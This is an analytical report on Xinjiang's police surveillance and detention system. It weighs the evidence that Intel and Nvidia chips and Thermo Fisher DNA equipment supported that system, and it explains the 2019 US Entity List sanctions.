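# Western Chips and Technology in Xinjiang Surveillance: Intel, Nvidia and Thermo Fisher

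## How Xinjiang's police use data, and what the 2019 sanctions restricted

Xinjiang, formally the Xinjiang Uyghur Autonomous Region, is in the far west of China. Most of China's nearly 11 million Uyghurs live there, alongside Kazakhs, Kyrgyz and other mostly Muslim peoples and a large population of Han Chinese, the national majority. Since late 2016 the region's police have run a mass surveillance system that gathers data on residents and picks out people for questioning or detention. Chinese companies built most of the system, but some of its technology came from the United States, including processors from Intel, graphics chips from Nvidia and DNA equipment from Thermo Fisher Scientific, a maker of laboratory instruments. In 2019 the US government restricted exports to Xinjiang's police and to several of their Chinese suppliers. People still dispute how much the American companies contributed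 and whether they share responsibility for what the police did.

### The crackdown

The campaign followed several years of violence. By the official count, riots in Urumqi, the regional capital, killed nearly 200 people in July 2009, most of them Han. Millward and Peterson (2020), in *China's System of Oppression in Xinjiang*, object that this count leaves out the many Uyghurs whom security forces and Han vigilantes killed over the next two days. They identify four premeditated attacks on civilians by Uyghurs in 2013 and 2014, in Beijing, Kunming and Urumqi, and see little evidence that a wider organisation was behind them. The government treated all the unrest as terrorism, and from 2014 its policy for the region put "stability maintenance" ahead of economic development.

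Chen Quanguo, previously the Communist Party's secretary in Tibet, became its secretary in Xinjiang in August 2016. In his first year he hired 100,000 security personnel and built thousands of street-corner police stations. From the spring of 2017 the authorities sent more than a million people to internment camps without trial, according to Millward and Peterson. The government calls the camps vocational training centres. Prosecutions through the ordinary legal system also rose, from fewer than 30,000 people in earlier years to more than 350,000 in 2017 and 2018.

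### From data to detention

Officials had wanted to merge the region's data since the 2009 riots. Three engineers who worked for the Xinjiang government at the time described the plan to Kang (2025) in *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*, an Associated Press investigation. They said police databases already ran on American products but were not connected. The plan eventually led to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which combines personal data from many sources and flags people to officials.

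Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published in May 2019, provides the closest technical look at the police data platform. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app officers use to communicate with the platform and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse-engineer it. The researchers could read the app's source code but had no password and never connected to the central system, which they call "largely a black box". Outsiders therefore know a good deal about what officers enter and what instructions they receive, but less about how the central system selects people.

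The platform collects data from cameras (some with facial recognition), checkpoints, devices that log nearby phones and computers, and visitor registers at schools and housing compounds. It also seems to draw on records of parcel deliveries. Officers and visiting officials enter other details by hand, including a person's height in centimetres and the colour of their car. The platform links all these records by national identity number. In a parallel campaign, the authorities collected DNA, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from residents aged 12 to 65.

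The software then tags people with labels such as "went on pilgrimage" and "studied abroad", according to Kang, who drew on a leaked copy of the software and on interviews with 16 former police officers, officials and engineers. In the app, Human Rights Watch found 36 types of person for officers to watch for and 51 suspicious network tools, including WhatsApp. Using too much electricity or a phone registered to somebody else could prompt an investigation. Much of this appeared to run on simple conditional rules, such as investigating a driver who is not the car's registered owner.

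It is unclear how sophisticated the system is. James Mulvenon, a specialist in classified Chinese documents at a US government contractor, told the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists that it was a machine-learning platform that substitutes artificial intelligence for human judgment. Human Rights Watch thought it might be less sophisticated than the authorities advertised. The app's code is better evidence of how the app works than an expert's description, but neither Mulvenon nor Human Rights Watch has seen enough of the central system to be sure how it works. The system's sophistication affects which chips it needs, because applying simple rules to a database takes little computing power, while recognising faces and number plates across thousands of video feeds takes a great deal and suits graphics chips.

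After the tagging, administrators questioned people and computed risk scores, often on a 100-point scale. They deducted points for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55, or being Uyghur. The platform also sent officers names as "investigative missions", with a form for recording whether the person seemed suspicious. The authorities put Kalbinur Sidik, a teacher, in charge of collecting information on her neighbours in Urumqi. She told Kang that in May 2017 a young official clicked a button marked "Push Alert" and the screen filled with the names of people who, the official explained, would be detained and interrogated.

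Police and administrators made the final decision to detain someone. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) found no sign that prosecutors or courts took part in these decisions, although China's constitution requires a prosecutor or court to approve an arrest. Its main evidence is the "Aksu List", a leaked spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from one prefecture, with the reason for each detention. One woman's entry gives "links to sensitive countries" and records four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, timed to the second. The organisation rang the number and reached her sister. Officials had written "terrorism" or "extremism" beside about a tenth of the names, but alleged no act of violence by any of those people. About four in five of them were detained because of something a relative or other connection had done.

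The best single source on the scale of this policing is an internal briefing, the Xinjiang Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14*, dated 25 June 2017 and leaked in 2019. Over seven days the platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons" to local governments in four southern prefectures. Officials sent 15,683 of them (64 per cent) to "education and training" and placed 706 under criminal detention, so about two in three of those flagged lost their liberty. Officials put another 2,096 under preventive surveillance and recorded 5,508 as people they could not detain for the time being. These included people who had moved away, dead people whose documents others still used, and university students and public officials, who were "difficult to handle". The prefecture figures in the English translation add up to 24,612, so one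 of them is probably a slip, and Millward and Peterson give the total as 24,421, but these differences barely change the proportion.

Sidik and five other former officers and administrators told Kang that officials also issued arrest quotas. An official who worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch that quotas led officers to arrest people at random, including drunks and people who argued with neighbours, and to accuse them of extremism. The same official admitted to asking leading questions to get through the backlog of checks the platform required. With quotas in force, the camps would have filled even without the platform, but it helped determine who was sent there and gave officials a reason to put on the form. Cameras often misidentified people, and engineers scrambled to fix a bug after the software wrongly put hundreds of people in the high-risk category, yet superiors told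 officers that "computers cannot lie".

The Xinjiang government denies all wrongdoing. It told the Associated Press that it uses surveillance technology to "prevent and combat terrorist and criminal activity", respects privacy and legal rights, and targets no ethnic group. It said there was "absolutely no such thing" as large-scale human rights violations. When the bulletins leaked, the Chinese government called them "pure fabrication and fake news", but Mulvenon, who examined them for the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, found that they completely matched the official templates for classified documents. The denial about ethnicity has some support, since Human Rights Watch judged most of the app's criteria neutral as to ethnicity and religion and thought that the platform collected data on everyone in the region. But neutral rules about phones and travel do not explain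 a score that deducts points for being Uyghur, and Human Rights Watch is confident that everyone on the Aksu List is Uyghur.

### The layers of the system, and who supplied them

A surveillance system of this kind combines layers of products from many makers. The table lists each layer with the foreign suppliers that Kang, Human Rights Watch and the Associated Press' *Detailed findings from AP investigation* link to policing in Xinjiang.

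| Layer | What it does | Foreign suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and sensors | Capture faces, vehicles and phones | Chinese makers dominate; Intel and Nvidia helped some of them add AI |
| Processors and GPUs | Do the calculations, in servers and in cameras | Intel, Nvidia |
| Servers and storage | Hold the data and run the programs | Dell, Seagate, Western Digital |
| Databases and cloud software | Organise records so that police can search them | Oracle, Microsoft, VMware |
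| Analysis software | Links records, tags people, produces lists | IBM's i2, which a Chinese firm copied |
| DNA records | Identify people from biological samples | Thermo Fisher |

Intel and Nvidia therefore belong mainly in the second row of the table. Intel makes the general-purpose processors found in most servers. Nvidia makes graphics processing units (GPUs), which suit image recognition because they do many calculations at once. Until the sanctions, both companies also worked with China's three biggest surveillance firms on AI cameras that police used across the country, including in Xinjiang. The Urumqi Cloud Computing Center, a supercomputing site built by the Chinese computer maker Sugon, used chips from both companies. Thermo Fisher belongs in the bottom row because it supplied some of the DNA sequencers that Xinjiang's police used to process residents' samples. Police can link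 a DNA profile to the same identity number as their other records, but the reasons for detention on the Aksu List concern conduct, contacts and relatives, not genetics.

In 2011 IBM bought i2, a program police use to analyse connections in their data. It licensed a Shanghai firm called Landasoft to sell i2 to Chinese police. Landasoft later left the partnership and offered a similar product of its own, which it showed at a closed exposition in Xinjiang in April 2015. It signed contracts with the region's police that autumn. According to Kang, this was the sorting software that powered the IJOP, and Landasoft had copied it from i2. The evidence comes from leaked emails and records, including one in which a Landasoft project manager wrote that "the platform is developed based on i2".

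IBM replied that it had ended its relations with Landasoft in 2014 and had prohibited sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015. It said it had no record of selling i2 to the Xinjiang public security bureau, the regional police authority, and knew of no dealings between Landasoft and that bureau. This only partly contradicts the investigation, because the Associated Press attributes the sales of i2 to Xinjiang's police to IBM's agents in China, and those sales may not appear in IBM's records. A company that copies a program also doesn't need to buy it again from its developer.

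Human Rights Watch examined procurement notices that list a different supplier for the IJOP, a subsidiary of the state-owned military contractor China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC). Another CETC company developed the phone app. CETC may have held the main contract while Landasoft provided the analytical core, but neither investigation explains how the two companies' roles relate.

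The software and the instructions of the officials who used it determined whether a pilgrimage or a foreign phone call was treated as suspicious, regardless of who assembled the system. An Intel processor would run Landasoft's program or a hospital's appointment system equally well. The chips are still important. Millward and Peterson wrote in 2020 that China had no viable substitutes of its own for Western chips and storage. Engineers told Kang that officials preferred Chinese hardware but could not replace foreign software. Both statements could be true if the Chinese-branded machines contained American chips.

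### What the Entity List restricts

The United States responded mainly through the Entity List, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security maintains. The list names foreign entities that the government has reasonable cause to believe are involved, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury adds names by majority vote and can remove them only by unanimous vote.

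Most export controls depend on what the product is, but the Entity List restricts exports according to who receives them. Once a body is on the list, an exporter may need a licence to send it goods, such as an ordinary server processor, that could go to another Chinese buyer without one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), the October rule on Xinjiang, requires a licence for all items subject to the Export Administration Regulations, which cover American-made goods, software and technology and some foreign products with American content. The requirement applies whether the listed body is the purchaser, an intermediary or the end user, and it extends to resales from third countries and transfers inside China.

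The sanctions stop short of a total ban because exporters can still apply for licenses. The bureau said it would consider applications case by case for eight categories of goods and software, largely protective gear and equipment for detecting explosives or dangerous agents, and for certain consumer and medical products that protect against chemical or biological agents. For everything else, including chips and DNA sequencers, it adopted a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. In practice, this comes close to a ban on lawful direct sales. But the rule did not cover equipment the police already had, and goods in transit on the day it took effect could still be delivered.

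A listing also does not automatically cover a listed body's affiliates. The Bureau of Industry and Security published a rule in September 2025 to extend the controls to affiliates of certain listed entities, but suspended it that November. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps the rule on hold until 10 January 2027.

The October rule took effect on 9 October 2019 and added 28 names. Twenty were police bodies: the Xinjiang public security bureau, 18 subordinate bureaus and the Xinjiang Police College. The other eight were the companies Dahua, Hikvision, iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime, Meiya Pico, Yitu and Yixin. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave human rights as the reason, tying all 28 to China's campaign of "repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. It distinguished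 police bodies "engaging in" activities contrary to US foreign policy from companies "enabling" them. The eight companies are a small share of the more than 1,400 Chinese firms that Millward and Peterson counted as providing recognition and tracking tools to Xinjiang's security and surveillance industry.

Sugon was not among the 28. The government had listed it on 24 June 2019, three and a half months earlier, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019). That rule added five Chinese bodies on grounds of national security and foreign policy, and does not mention Xinjiang. It describes Sugon as one of three organisations leading China's development of exascale computers, which can do a billion billion calculations a second, and notes that it had publicly acknowledged military users.

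Later accounts have confused the two listings. *Xinjiang* (2020), a December 2020 letter from the chairs of the Congressional-Executive Commission on China to Nvidia's chief executive, counts Sugon among the bodies that Washington had listed since October 2019 for their role in abuses in the region. The Federal Register does not support that. From June 2019 American companies needed a licence to ship chips to Sugon, which officials would refuse by default, but the reason they gave was China's military computing, not the policing of Uyghurs.

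## Intel and Nvidia chips: what registers, publicity, tenders and leaks show

In November 2020 the New York Times reported that Intel and Nvidia chips powered the Urumqi Cloud Computing Center, and that Chinese security forces used the center to watch Uyghurs and other minorities. In early December Representative Jim McGovern and Senator Marco Rubio, who led the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, wrote to the chief executives of both companies. The Office of Rep. Jim McGovern (2020) released the letter to Intel, and the Commission released the one to Nvidia. The letters are almost identical, except that Nvidia's has an extra question about the chip designer Arm.

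In both letters, the lawmakers cite "publicly available information" that they say points to predictive policing at the center, in which police search huge quantities of video and other data for behaviour the Communist Party considers dangerous or disloyal. They don't identify this information. They asked whether the companies had known about the police use, what they had checked before selling, how many export licences they had applied for, and how much they earned from Chinese bodies on the Entity List.

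Intel confirmed receiving the lawmakers' letter but would not say whether its chief executive planned to reply, according to Nextgov's *Intel, Nvidia Face Questions from Lawmakers on Sale of Supercomputing Chips* (2020). Intel said it did not tolerate the use of its products to violate human rights and would restrict or stop business with a partner if it learned of a concern. Nvidia declined to comment. Nextgov added that the Times had found no evidence that the sales to Sugon, the center's builder, broke any law, though it reported that both companies were still selling to Sugon. Those later sales could have been lawful if the companies had licences or if the products fell outside American export rules.

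### The public register

The best evidence for the chips themselves is the TOP500, a twice-yearly public ranking of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. Its *Xinjiang SC Center* page lists two machines, both made by Sugon, and puts their owner in the "Government" segment. The page leaves the city blank, but the maker and a peak rank of 135 match the letters' description of the Urumqi center.

| | 2018 machine | 2019 machine |
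|---|---|---|
| Intel processor | Xeon E5-2680v4 | Xeon Gold 5118 |
| Nvidia GPU | Tesla P100 | Tesla V100 |
| Measured speed | 1.418 petaflops | 2.115 petaflops |
| Theoretical peak | 2.414 petaflops | 3.903 petaflops |
| First rank | 221 (November 2018) | 135 (November 2019) |

A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second. The ranking uses measured speed, which is what the machine achieved on a standard mathematical test. The theoretical peak is what its chips could do if they never had to wait for data. By measured speed, the 2019 machine was a respectable supercomputer, but the exascale computers that Sugon was helping China to develop would be more than 400 times as fast.

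A machine also drops down the list as others build faster ones, even if its own performance doesn't change. The center's best rank on each list fell from 177 in June 2020 to 210 that November and 467 in November 2023, the last list on which it appears. In December 2020 the lawmakers wrote that the center was "currently" the 135th most powerful supercomputer in the world, but that rank was a year old. The error doesn't affect their case about the chips and how the police used them.

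More importantly, the dates don't show whether Intel and Nvidia shipped the second machine's chips before or after Washington listed Sugon in June 2019. The machine first appears in the ranking that November, and TOP500 gives only the year 2019 for it. The register also doesn't show how many chips each machine contained or who sold them to Sugon.

The register shows that a government body in Xinjiang owned Sugon machines with Intel and Nvidia chips, but not what the center was used for. The owner could be a police force or a weather service, and a speed test does not reveal what software a computer normally runs. The GPUs make the reported police use plausible, but they would also suit scientific simulation. The claim about policing therefore rests on the newspaper's reporting and on public information that the letters mention but do not identify.

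### What the companies advertised, and two kinds of leak

The 2025 Associated Press investigation that traced the IJOP's software to Landasoft also looked at chips. Its reporters used tens of thousands of leaked emails and databases from a Chinese surveillance company, confidential government and corporate documents, Chinese-language marketing, and thousands of procurement records, many of them from ChinaFile, the Asia Society's online magazine. They also interviewed more than 100 current and former engineers, executives, officials and police officers in China and the United States.

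The leaked emails that the investigation quotes are mostly about Landasoft, rather than Intel or Nvidia. Where it names a source for its findings about chips, it usually cites a company's own posts or marketing material, or a procurement record. Marketing is good evidence that a company knew who its partner was and what the product was for, because the company wrote it. It is weaker evidence of how much was sold, because companies tend to exaggerate their partnerships.

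According to the Associated Press, Nvidia and Intel worked on AI cameras with China's three biggest surveillance companies until the United States imposed sanctions. IPVM, an American research and media organisation that covers the surveillance industry, identifies the three largest camera makers as Hikvision, Dahua and Uniview.

Two of these, Hikvision and Dahua, were major contractors in Xinjiang. Healy (2021) counted nearly $1 billion in Xinjiang contracts for Dahua in *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China*, an expert report for the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London. One Hikvision contract in Moyu County required facial recognition cameras at the entrances of 967 mosques, and another in Pishan County covered a re-education camp. Hikvision has said that it neither controls nor knows how its technology is used in Xinjiang, but according to Healy, these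 contracts had it build and run the systems for years. The American companies were therefore helping to improve the products of firms that supplied Xinjiang's police on a large scale. The cameras at the mosques may or may not have contained American chips, because Hikvision and Dahua sold many models.

The end date is also less clear than "until sanctions" suggests. Washington listed Hikvision and Dahua in October 2019 but Uniview only in 2024. Biometric Update's *Intel partnerships with sanctioned Chinese facial recognition companies revealed* reports that in August 2025 Forbes found Intel had a partnership with Uniview. It adds that Intel's Chinese-language website also mentioned partnerships with Hikvision. The American Bazaar describes the Uniview product as a camera system that uses Intel technology to detect and classify objects and images. Web pages can stay up after a partnership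 ends, so this does not prove that Intel shipped anything to either firm after its listing, nor does it reliably show when the work stopped.

In 2022, Nvidia wrote on WeChat, the Chinese social media platform, that two smaller surveillance companies, Watrix and GEOAI, had used its chips to train patrol drones and systems that recognise people by their walk. Nvidia told the Associated Press that those relationships have ended. In an older post, from 2013 or later, it said that a Chinese police institute used its chips for research on surveillance technology. Nvidia replied that it does not currently work with Chinese police, but did not address past work. It also told Kang that it makes no surveillance systems or software. The posts are consistent with this, as they describe others building such systems on its chips. Neither post says that the technology was used in Xinjiang.

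Intel has a closer link to Xinjiang's police through Hisign, a Chinese fingerprint company that sold to them. In 2019 marketing material, Intel said it had worked with Hisign to make the company's fingerprint readers more effective, and that a municipal police bureau had tested the new reader in real conditions. Chinese media still described Hisign as an Intel partner in 2024. Intel told the Associated Press that it had had no technical engagement with Hisign since 2024 and would "act swiftly" if it learned of any "credible misuse". It is unclear whether the readers Hisign sold in Xinjiang were the ones Intel had helped to improve.

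Kalbinur Sidik, the teacher who watched an official press the "Push Alert" button in Urumqi, told Kang that she saw the logos of Oracle, Microsoft and Intel come up on screens at the district office. She also recalled an official saying that they had "spent a lot of money to import foreign technology". Her account is good evidence that officials used computers with Intel processors to send people's names for detention. But most office computers at the time had Intel processors, so her account is weak evidence of any special relationship between Intel and the police.

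Another kind of leak directly links an Nvidia product to the recognition of Uyghurs. IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) describes a confidential test report that the Chinese technology company Huawei had left on its public website. In January 2018, Huawei tested whether Megvii's facial recognition software worked on its video equipment. The report lists a "Uyghur alert" among the software's basic functions and records that this function passed. The system ran on Nvidia's Tesla P4, a GPU praised in the report for speeding up the AI.

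Megvii said its products were not designed to target ethnic groups, which is hard to reconcile with a function called "Uyghur alert". Huawei said that this was only a test and had seen no real-world use. That claim is harder to judge, because the report names no place where the system was installed. IPVM says it is unknown whether Nvidia knew about this use. Nvidia had promoted the combination of its chip with Huawei's video system in a September 2017 blog post that it later deleted, but it could have done so without knowing which functions Megvii would add. The document shows that the chip could run ethnic profiling software, and that two large Chinese companies had checked that it did.

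### Police tenders for ethnic profiling

Chinese police have also issued tenders for analytics that detect Uyghurs. In a tender, a public body describes what it wants to buy and companies bid to supply it. According to IPVM's *China Uyghur Analytic Projects Require Intel And NVIDIA, Intel Condemns, NVIDIA Silent*, at least eight police projects required Nvidia and Intel chips to run such analytics.

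Software of this kind classifies a face as Uyghur or not, whereas ordinary facial recognition is used to identify the person. Healy stresses that this ability is not a by-product of ordinary facial recognition. Developers have to train a separate system, probably on thousands of Uyghur faces labelled by hand, so anyone who orders one is deliberately seeking ethnic profiling. The software may not work well. In a draft guideline from 2017, the government asked for only 70 per cent accuracy, according to IPVM, which expected serious errors. At that level, the police would be stopping or recording many people because the software had misclassified them.

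These tenders are useful because they specify both the chip and its purpose, which the TOP500 does not. Intel told IPVM that it had not known about the projects, condemned the use, and said it did not always control where its chips end up. Nvidia did not respond. Intel's claims that it did not know and lacked control are plausible for chips sold through distributors and server makers. The tenders cannot disprove either claim, because the police could write them without consulting the manufacturer.

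The tenders are weaker evidence about Xinjiang. IPVM separately published a list of 12 government projects from 2018 and 2019 that required Uyghur analytics, and none of them is in the region. The buyers include the provincial police in Gansu, a district police force in Beijing and a court in Guangxi. It is not clear whether the eight projects that specified American chips overlap with these 12, or whether any of the eight was in Xinjiang. The tenders do show that police elsewhere in China were also looking for Uyghurs, and that some of them considered Intel and Nvidia chips suitable for the task.

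Such purchases continued after the 2019 sanctions. The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023) describes a Hikvision system in Hainan, at the opposite end of the country from Xinjiang. The contract, dated December 2022, called for 210 cameras, according to Turkistan Times' *GPU giant says you can't stop secondary sales*. This time Nvidia said that it could not control resale or stop other companies from naming its products in their marketing and design guides. That may well be true, and it means that Nvidia's name in a contract does not prove that Nvidia made the sale.

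### The school in Yanqi

C4ADS, a US nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, conducted the largest search of Xinjiang's own records. In *Hardwired Repression*, Kondi (2026) reviewed about 420,000 projects that Xinjiang authorities had approved and identified those that mentioned data centers. Intel processors appeared across these projects. Some projects required compatibility with Nvidia and AMD products, which is weaker than requiring their purchase. Other documents required Chinese technology, and Kondi suggests that officials still wanted compatibility partly because new Chinese systems had to work with older Western ones.

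The most detailed example is Yanqi Vocational Technical School. It belongs to the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation under American sanctions that runs cities, farms and companies in the region. In October 2024 the school signed a contract worth 796,900 yuan, about $113,000, for a "smart campus". The contract called for 15 Hikvision facial recognition terminals, five in the cafeteria and ten at building entrances. Each was to hold a database of 50,000 faces, identify a student in under 0.2 seconds and send an alert with a photograph when someone broke a curfew or entered a restricted area.

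Kondi's main text says that ten desktop computers with Intel processors and Nvidia GeForce RTX 4060 Ti cards handle the facial recognition, and treats the system as running. The endnotes support a more limited claim, because the contract allowed either an Intel or an AMD processor and either an Nvidia or an AMD graphics card in the desktops. AMD is also American, so the buyer was asking for American technology either way, but a supplier could have met these terms without using any Intel or Nvidia chips. The contract did require an Intel processor and an Nvidia RTX 3050 for one other computer, intended for video editing.

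It is unknown whether the supplier delivered any of this. The work was due to finish by March 2025, but according to an endnote, no public source confirms the project's status. It is also unclear how the chips are used. If each terminal holds its own database and recognises a face in a fraction of a second, the matching may happen inside the terminal, and the desktops may only collect the results and produce attendance reports. The contract is solid evidence of what the school wanted, including close surveillance of its students. It does not establish that Nvidia chips track those students, because that also depends on which cards arrived and what they do.

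The graphics cards are consumer products made for playing video games. Chips above a certain level of computing power need a US licence for any buyer in China. These cards fall below that level, but a sale could still need a licence if the recipient was on the Entity List. A school can track several thousand meals and curfews a week with equipment from an ordinary computer shop, because a system like this requires little computing power.

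C4ADS chose the school for its close ties to the Corps, and warns readers not to extrapolate from its case studies. The same caution applies to the report's own conclusion that Western technology "remains integral" to the data centers behind surveillance in the region. The large number of records makes it likely that officials often specify American products, but the records can't show how often officials receive them or how many of the projects involve the police.

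C4ADS's later *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) distinguishes the stages of a purchase more carefully. It covers universities and research institutes elsewhere in China, and marks which of its examples are awarded contracts and which are tenders still waiting for a supplier. A state telecommunications institute had awarded a contract for four Nvidia A100 chips, which have needed a licence since 2022, while Shanghai Maritime University had only invited bids for its two A800s. An award is better evidence than an invitation because a supplier has committed to finding the chips, though they may still never arrive.

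### Plans for 115,000 restricted chips

The largest figure in the debate comes from July 2025, when Bloomberg reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in data centers in Xinjiang and the neighbouring province of Qinghai. Most of these installations were still only planned. The chips were H100s and H200s, powerful AI chips that the United States had restricted since 2022. According to RCR Wireless News' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*, Bloomberg's reporters used investment approvals, tenders and company filings. They found that local governments had approved 39 projects in the last quarter of 2024, and that by June 2025 at least seven were under construction or had won tenders to provide AI computing.

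There is good reason to doubt that the companies could get the chips. American officials estimated that only about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, so the plans would have needed more than four times that number. People familiar with the black market told Bloomberg they knew of no network that could smuggle over 100,000. Nvidia said that asking for restricted chips online was far from building a working data center, and that it provided no support or repairs for such chips. Nvidia has an interest in playing the problem down, but its view is consistent with the officials' estimate.

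Even if every chip had arrived, it would be a mistake to count them all as part of the police system, because most of the region's data centers appear to be looking for customers elsewhere. Cheap solar, wind and coal power attracts them to Xinjiang. Xinhua's *Riding AI boom, NW China emerges as key computing hub* (2026) describes a computing cluster in the Xinjiang city of Hami where telecommunications, cloud and technology companies have moved in and clients compete for capacity. Xinhua is China's state news agency and would be unlikely to mention a police customer, but the business it describes makes sense without one, since training an AI model takes a great deal of electricity and can be done thousands of kilometres from the people who will use it.

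Commercial and state computing overlap in places. About 70 per cent of the computing power in the projects Bloomberg identified was to go into a single compound backed by the Xinjiang government. Kondi found that China Telecom's Xinjiang subsidiary, which operates at least four data centers in the region, serves both commercial customers and the Production and Construction Corps. Its contracts with the Corps cover a statistics bureau's servers, an education bureau's equipment room and a medical insurance platform worth about 7.6 million yuan. The subsidiary also serves an "A Unit", a label Chinese government documents generally use for military or intelligence agencies.

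The contracts show that one large company is both a commercial and a government provider, which is narrower than Kondi's conclusion that the line between the two has dissolved. A medical insurance database could become a source for the police, given how many other records the IJOP already combines, but none of these contracts mentions this. The published accounts of the 39 planned data centers also do not identify any police force as a customer.

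## Thermo Fisher's DNA equipment: what tenders, research and product pages show

Thermo Fisher's link to Xinjiang's police is more direct than the chip makers' because police laboratories buy DNA equipment by brand and for an obvious purpose, while Intel and Nvidia chips usually reached the police inside other companies' machines. It is harder to establish how much of the region's DNA campaign used Thermo Fisher's products, and whether those products can distinguish Uyghurs from other ethnic groups.

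### Blood from health checks

Human Rights Watch's *China: Minority Region Collects DNA from Millions* (2017) includes a translation of the official guidelines for the campaign, which the Aksu city government circulated in July 2017. Party officials and police officers collected photographs, fingerprints and iris scans. Local health authorities took the blood through Physicals for All, a free annual check-up programme. They sent the county police each person's blood type and a card carrying a blood sample, from which the police were to make a DNA profile. The age limits of 12 and 65 did not apply to "focus personnel" (people the authorities considered a threat to stability) or to their immediate families.

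The check-ups also had a medical purpose. They began in 2016, and the Chinese press reported that some participants learned of illnesses and received treatment. But Human Rights Watch found nothing in the public descriptions of the programme telling participants that it would take their DNA, and no sign that they could opt out. A Uyghur man who had a check-up in Kashgar in 2016 thought officials would have seen a refusal as disloyalty. He said the health authorities never gave him his results.

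News reports often cite 36 million participants in the check-ups, a figure Rappler attributes to Xinhua. This cannot be a count of individuals, because Xinjiang had about 24.5 million people, according to Biometric Update. Xinhua also reported 18.8 million participants for 2017 alone, which would leave about 17 million for 2016. The 36 million figure is therefore most likely the number of check-ups over two years, with many people counted twice.

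This figure does not count DNA profiles either. The regional government did not authorise the population programme that called for DNA until February 2017, and a laboratory must process a blood card to produce a profile. The police also took DNA outside the check-ups, including from passport applicants, and the number of profiles they made is unknown.

### From a blood spot to a profile

Human DNA is a chain of about three billion chemical letters, nearly all the same between people. At certain sites, a short run of letters, often four, repeats several times in a row, and the number of repeats varies from person to person. Geneticists call these short tandem repeats, or STRs. Everyone has two copies of each site, one from each parent. A person might have 9 repeats on one copy and 12 on the other.

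An STR kit contains chemicals that find about 20 of these sites in a sample, copy them many times and attach a fluorescent dye. A technician loads the copies into a genetic analyser, where an electric field pulls them through a very thin tube. Short fragments travel faster than long ones, and a laser makes the dye glow as each fragment passes. The machine works out the fragment's length from its travel time, and the software converts the length into a number of repeats. The resulting profile is about 20 pairs of numbers. Two unrelated people almost never have the same profile. A parent and child share at least one number in nearly every pair, so police can also search a database for relatives.

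Sequencing means reading the letters of DNA in order. A whole genome sequence covers all three billion letters and can reveal disease risks and detailed ancestry, which a profile of 20 pairs of numbers mostly cannot do.

News reports often say "sequencer" for both kinds of machine, partly because some genetic analysers can also sequence short stretches of DNA. The Intercept (2022) uses the word for a police machine in Tibet whose model number matches a Thermo Fisher genetic analyser. Instrument Business Outlook's *Thermo Fisher Scientific Halts Sequencer Sales in Xinjiang* (2019) describes the company's 2019 decision as covering "NGS systems", the next-generation machines that can sequence whole genomes. Thermo Fisher's chief executive, Marc Casper (2023), referred to "DNA sequencing for human identification" in a letter to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, then called the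 machine a "Capillary Electrophoresis instrument", the technical name for this kind of analyser. In accounts of police purchases, "sequencer" will often mean an analyser used with STR kits.

Casper also said the instrument processes fewer than 100 samples in eight hours. Running day and night, it could process at most about 110,000 a year. Profiling all 18.8 million participants from 2017 within a year would take at least 170 such machines, or fewer if they were larger.

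### What the police bought

In September 2016, Xinjiang's police invited bids for DNA sequencers on a scale that suggested to Human Rights Watch that the police planned to profile large numbers of people. In June 2017, Human Rights Watch discovered that Thermo Fisher had sold DNA equipment to the regional public security bureau (Human Rights Watch, 2018). It wrote to the company that month and again in August. Thermo Fisher replied to the first letter that it did not share information about customers and that "it is not possible for us to monitor" how all its products were used, but it did not answer the second.

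Thermo Fisher supplied "some" of the machines, and no public source gives its share. It was not the only American supplier. ChinaFile's *American Company Sold DNA Analysis Equipment to Security Officials in Xinjiang* describes a 2015 plan by the police of the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps to buy an STR system made by Promega, a Wisconsin company, through its authorised distributor. Such products are standard in police work. AFSC's *Thermo Fisher Scientific Inc*, a profile by an American Quaker organisation, notes that 18 of the 38 kits the FBI lists for its own DNA database belong to Thermo Fisher or its subsidiaries. In Xinjiang, though, the police were sampling people they did not suspect of any crime.

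In February 2019 the New York Times reported that researchers at China's Ministry of Public Security had applied for patents on ways to sort people by ethnicity from their DNA. They had taken samples from Uyghurs and compared them with others, including some from the laboratory of Kenneth Kidd, a Yale geneticist. The patents are good evidence that police scientists wanted to infer ethnicity, but they do not establish that an ordinary STR kit can do it.

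Thermo Fisher's researchers also worked on products for China's police. Biometric Update reports that a 2020 report by the think tank Australian Strategic Policy Institute cites a company researcher who described kits made for the ministry, including one developed for the genotypes of Uyghurs, Tibetans and Hui, a Muslim people. According to a shareholder proposal published by the American investor coalition ICCR (2026), a journal retracted a Thermo Fisher study in January 2025 because nobody could verify that people in China had consented to the collection of their DNA data.

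### Can the kits identify Uyghurs?

Until the Associated Press contacted it in August 2025, Thermo Fisher advertised its kits on its website as made for China's national DNA database. It described them as "designed" for people in China, including minorities such as Uyghurs and Tibetans. The website also featured the work of a Chinese police researcher who had spoken at a 2016 conference about using the kits to identify Uyghurs and Manchus. Thermo Fisher told the Associated Press that the kits work across diverse populations but "do not have the capability to distinguish among specific ethnic groups".

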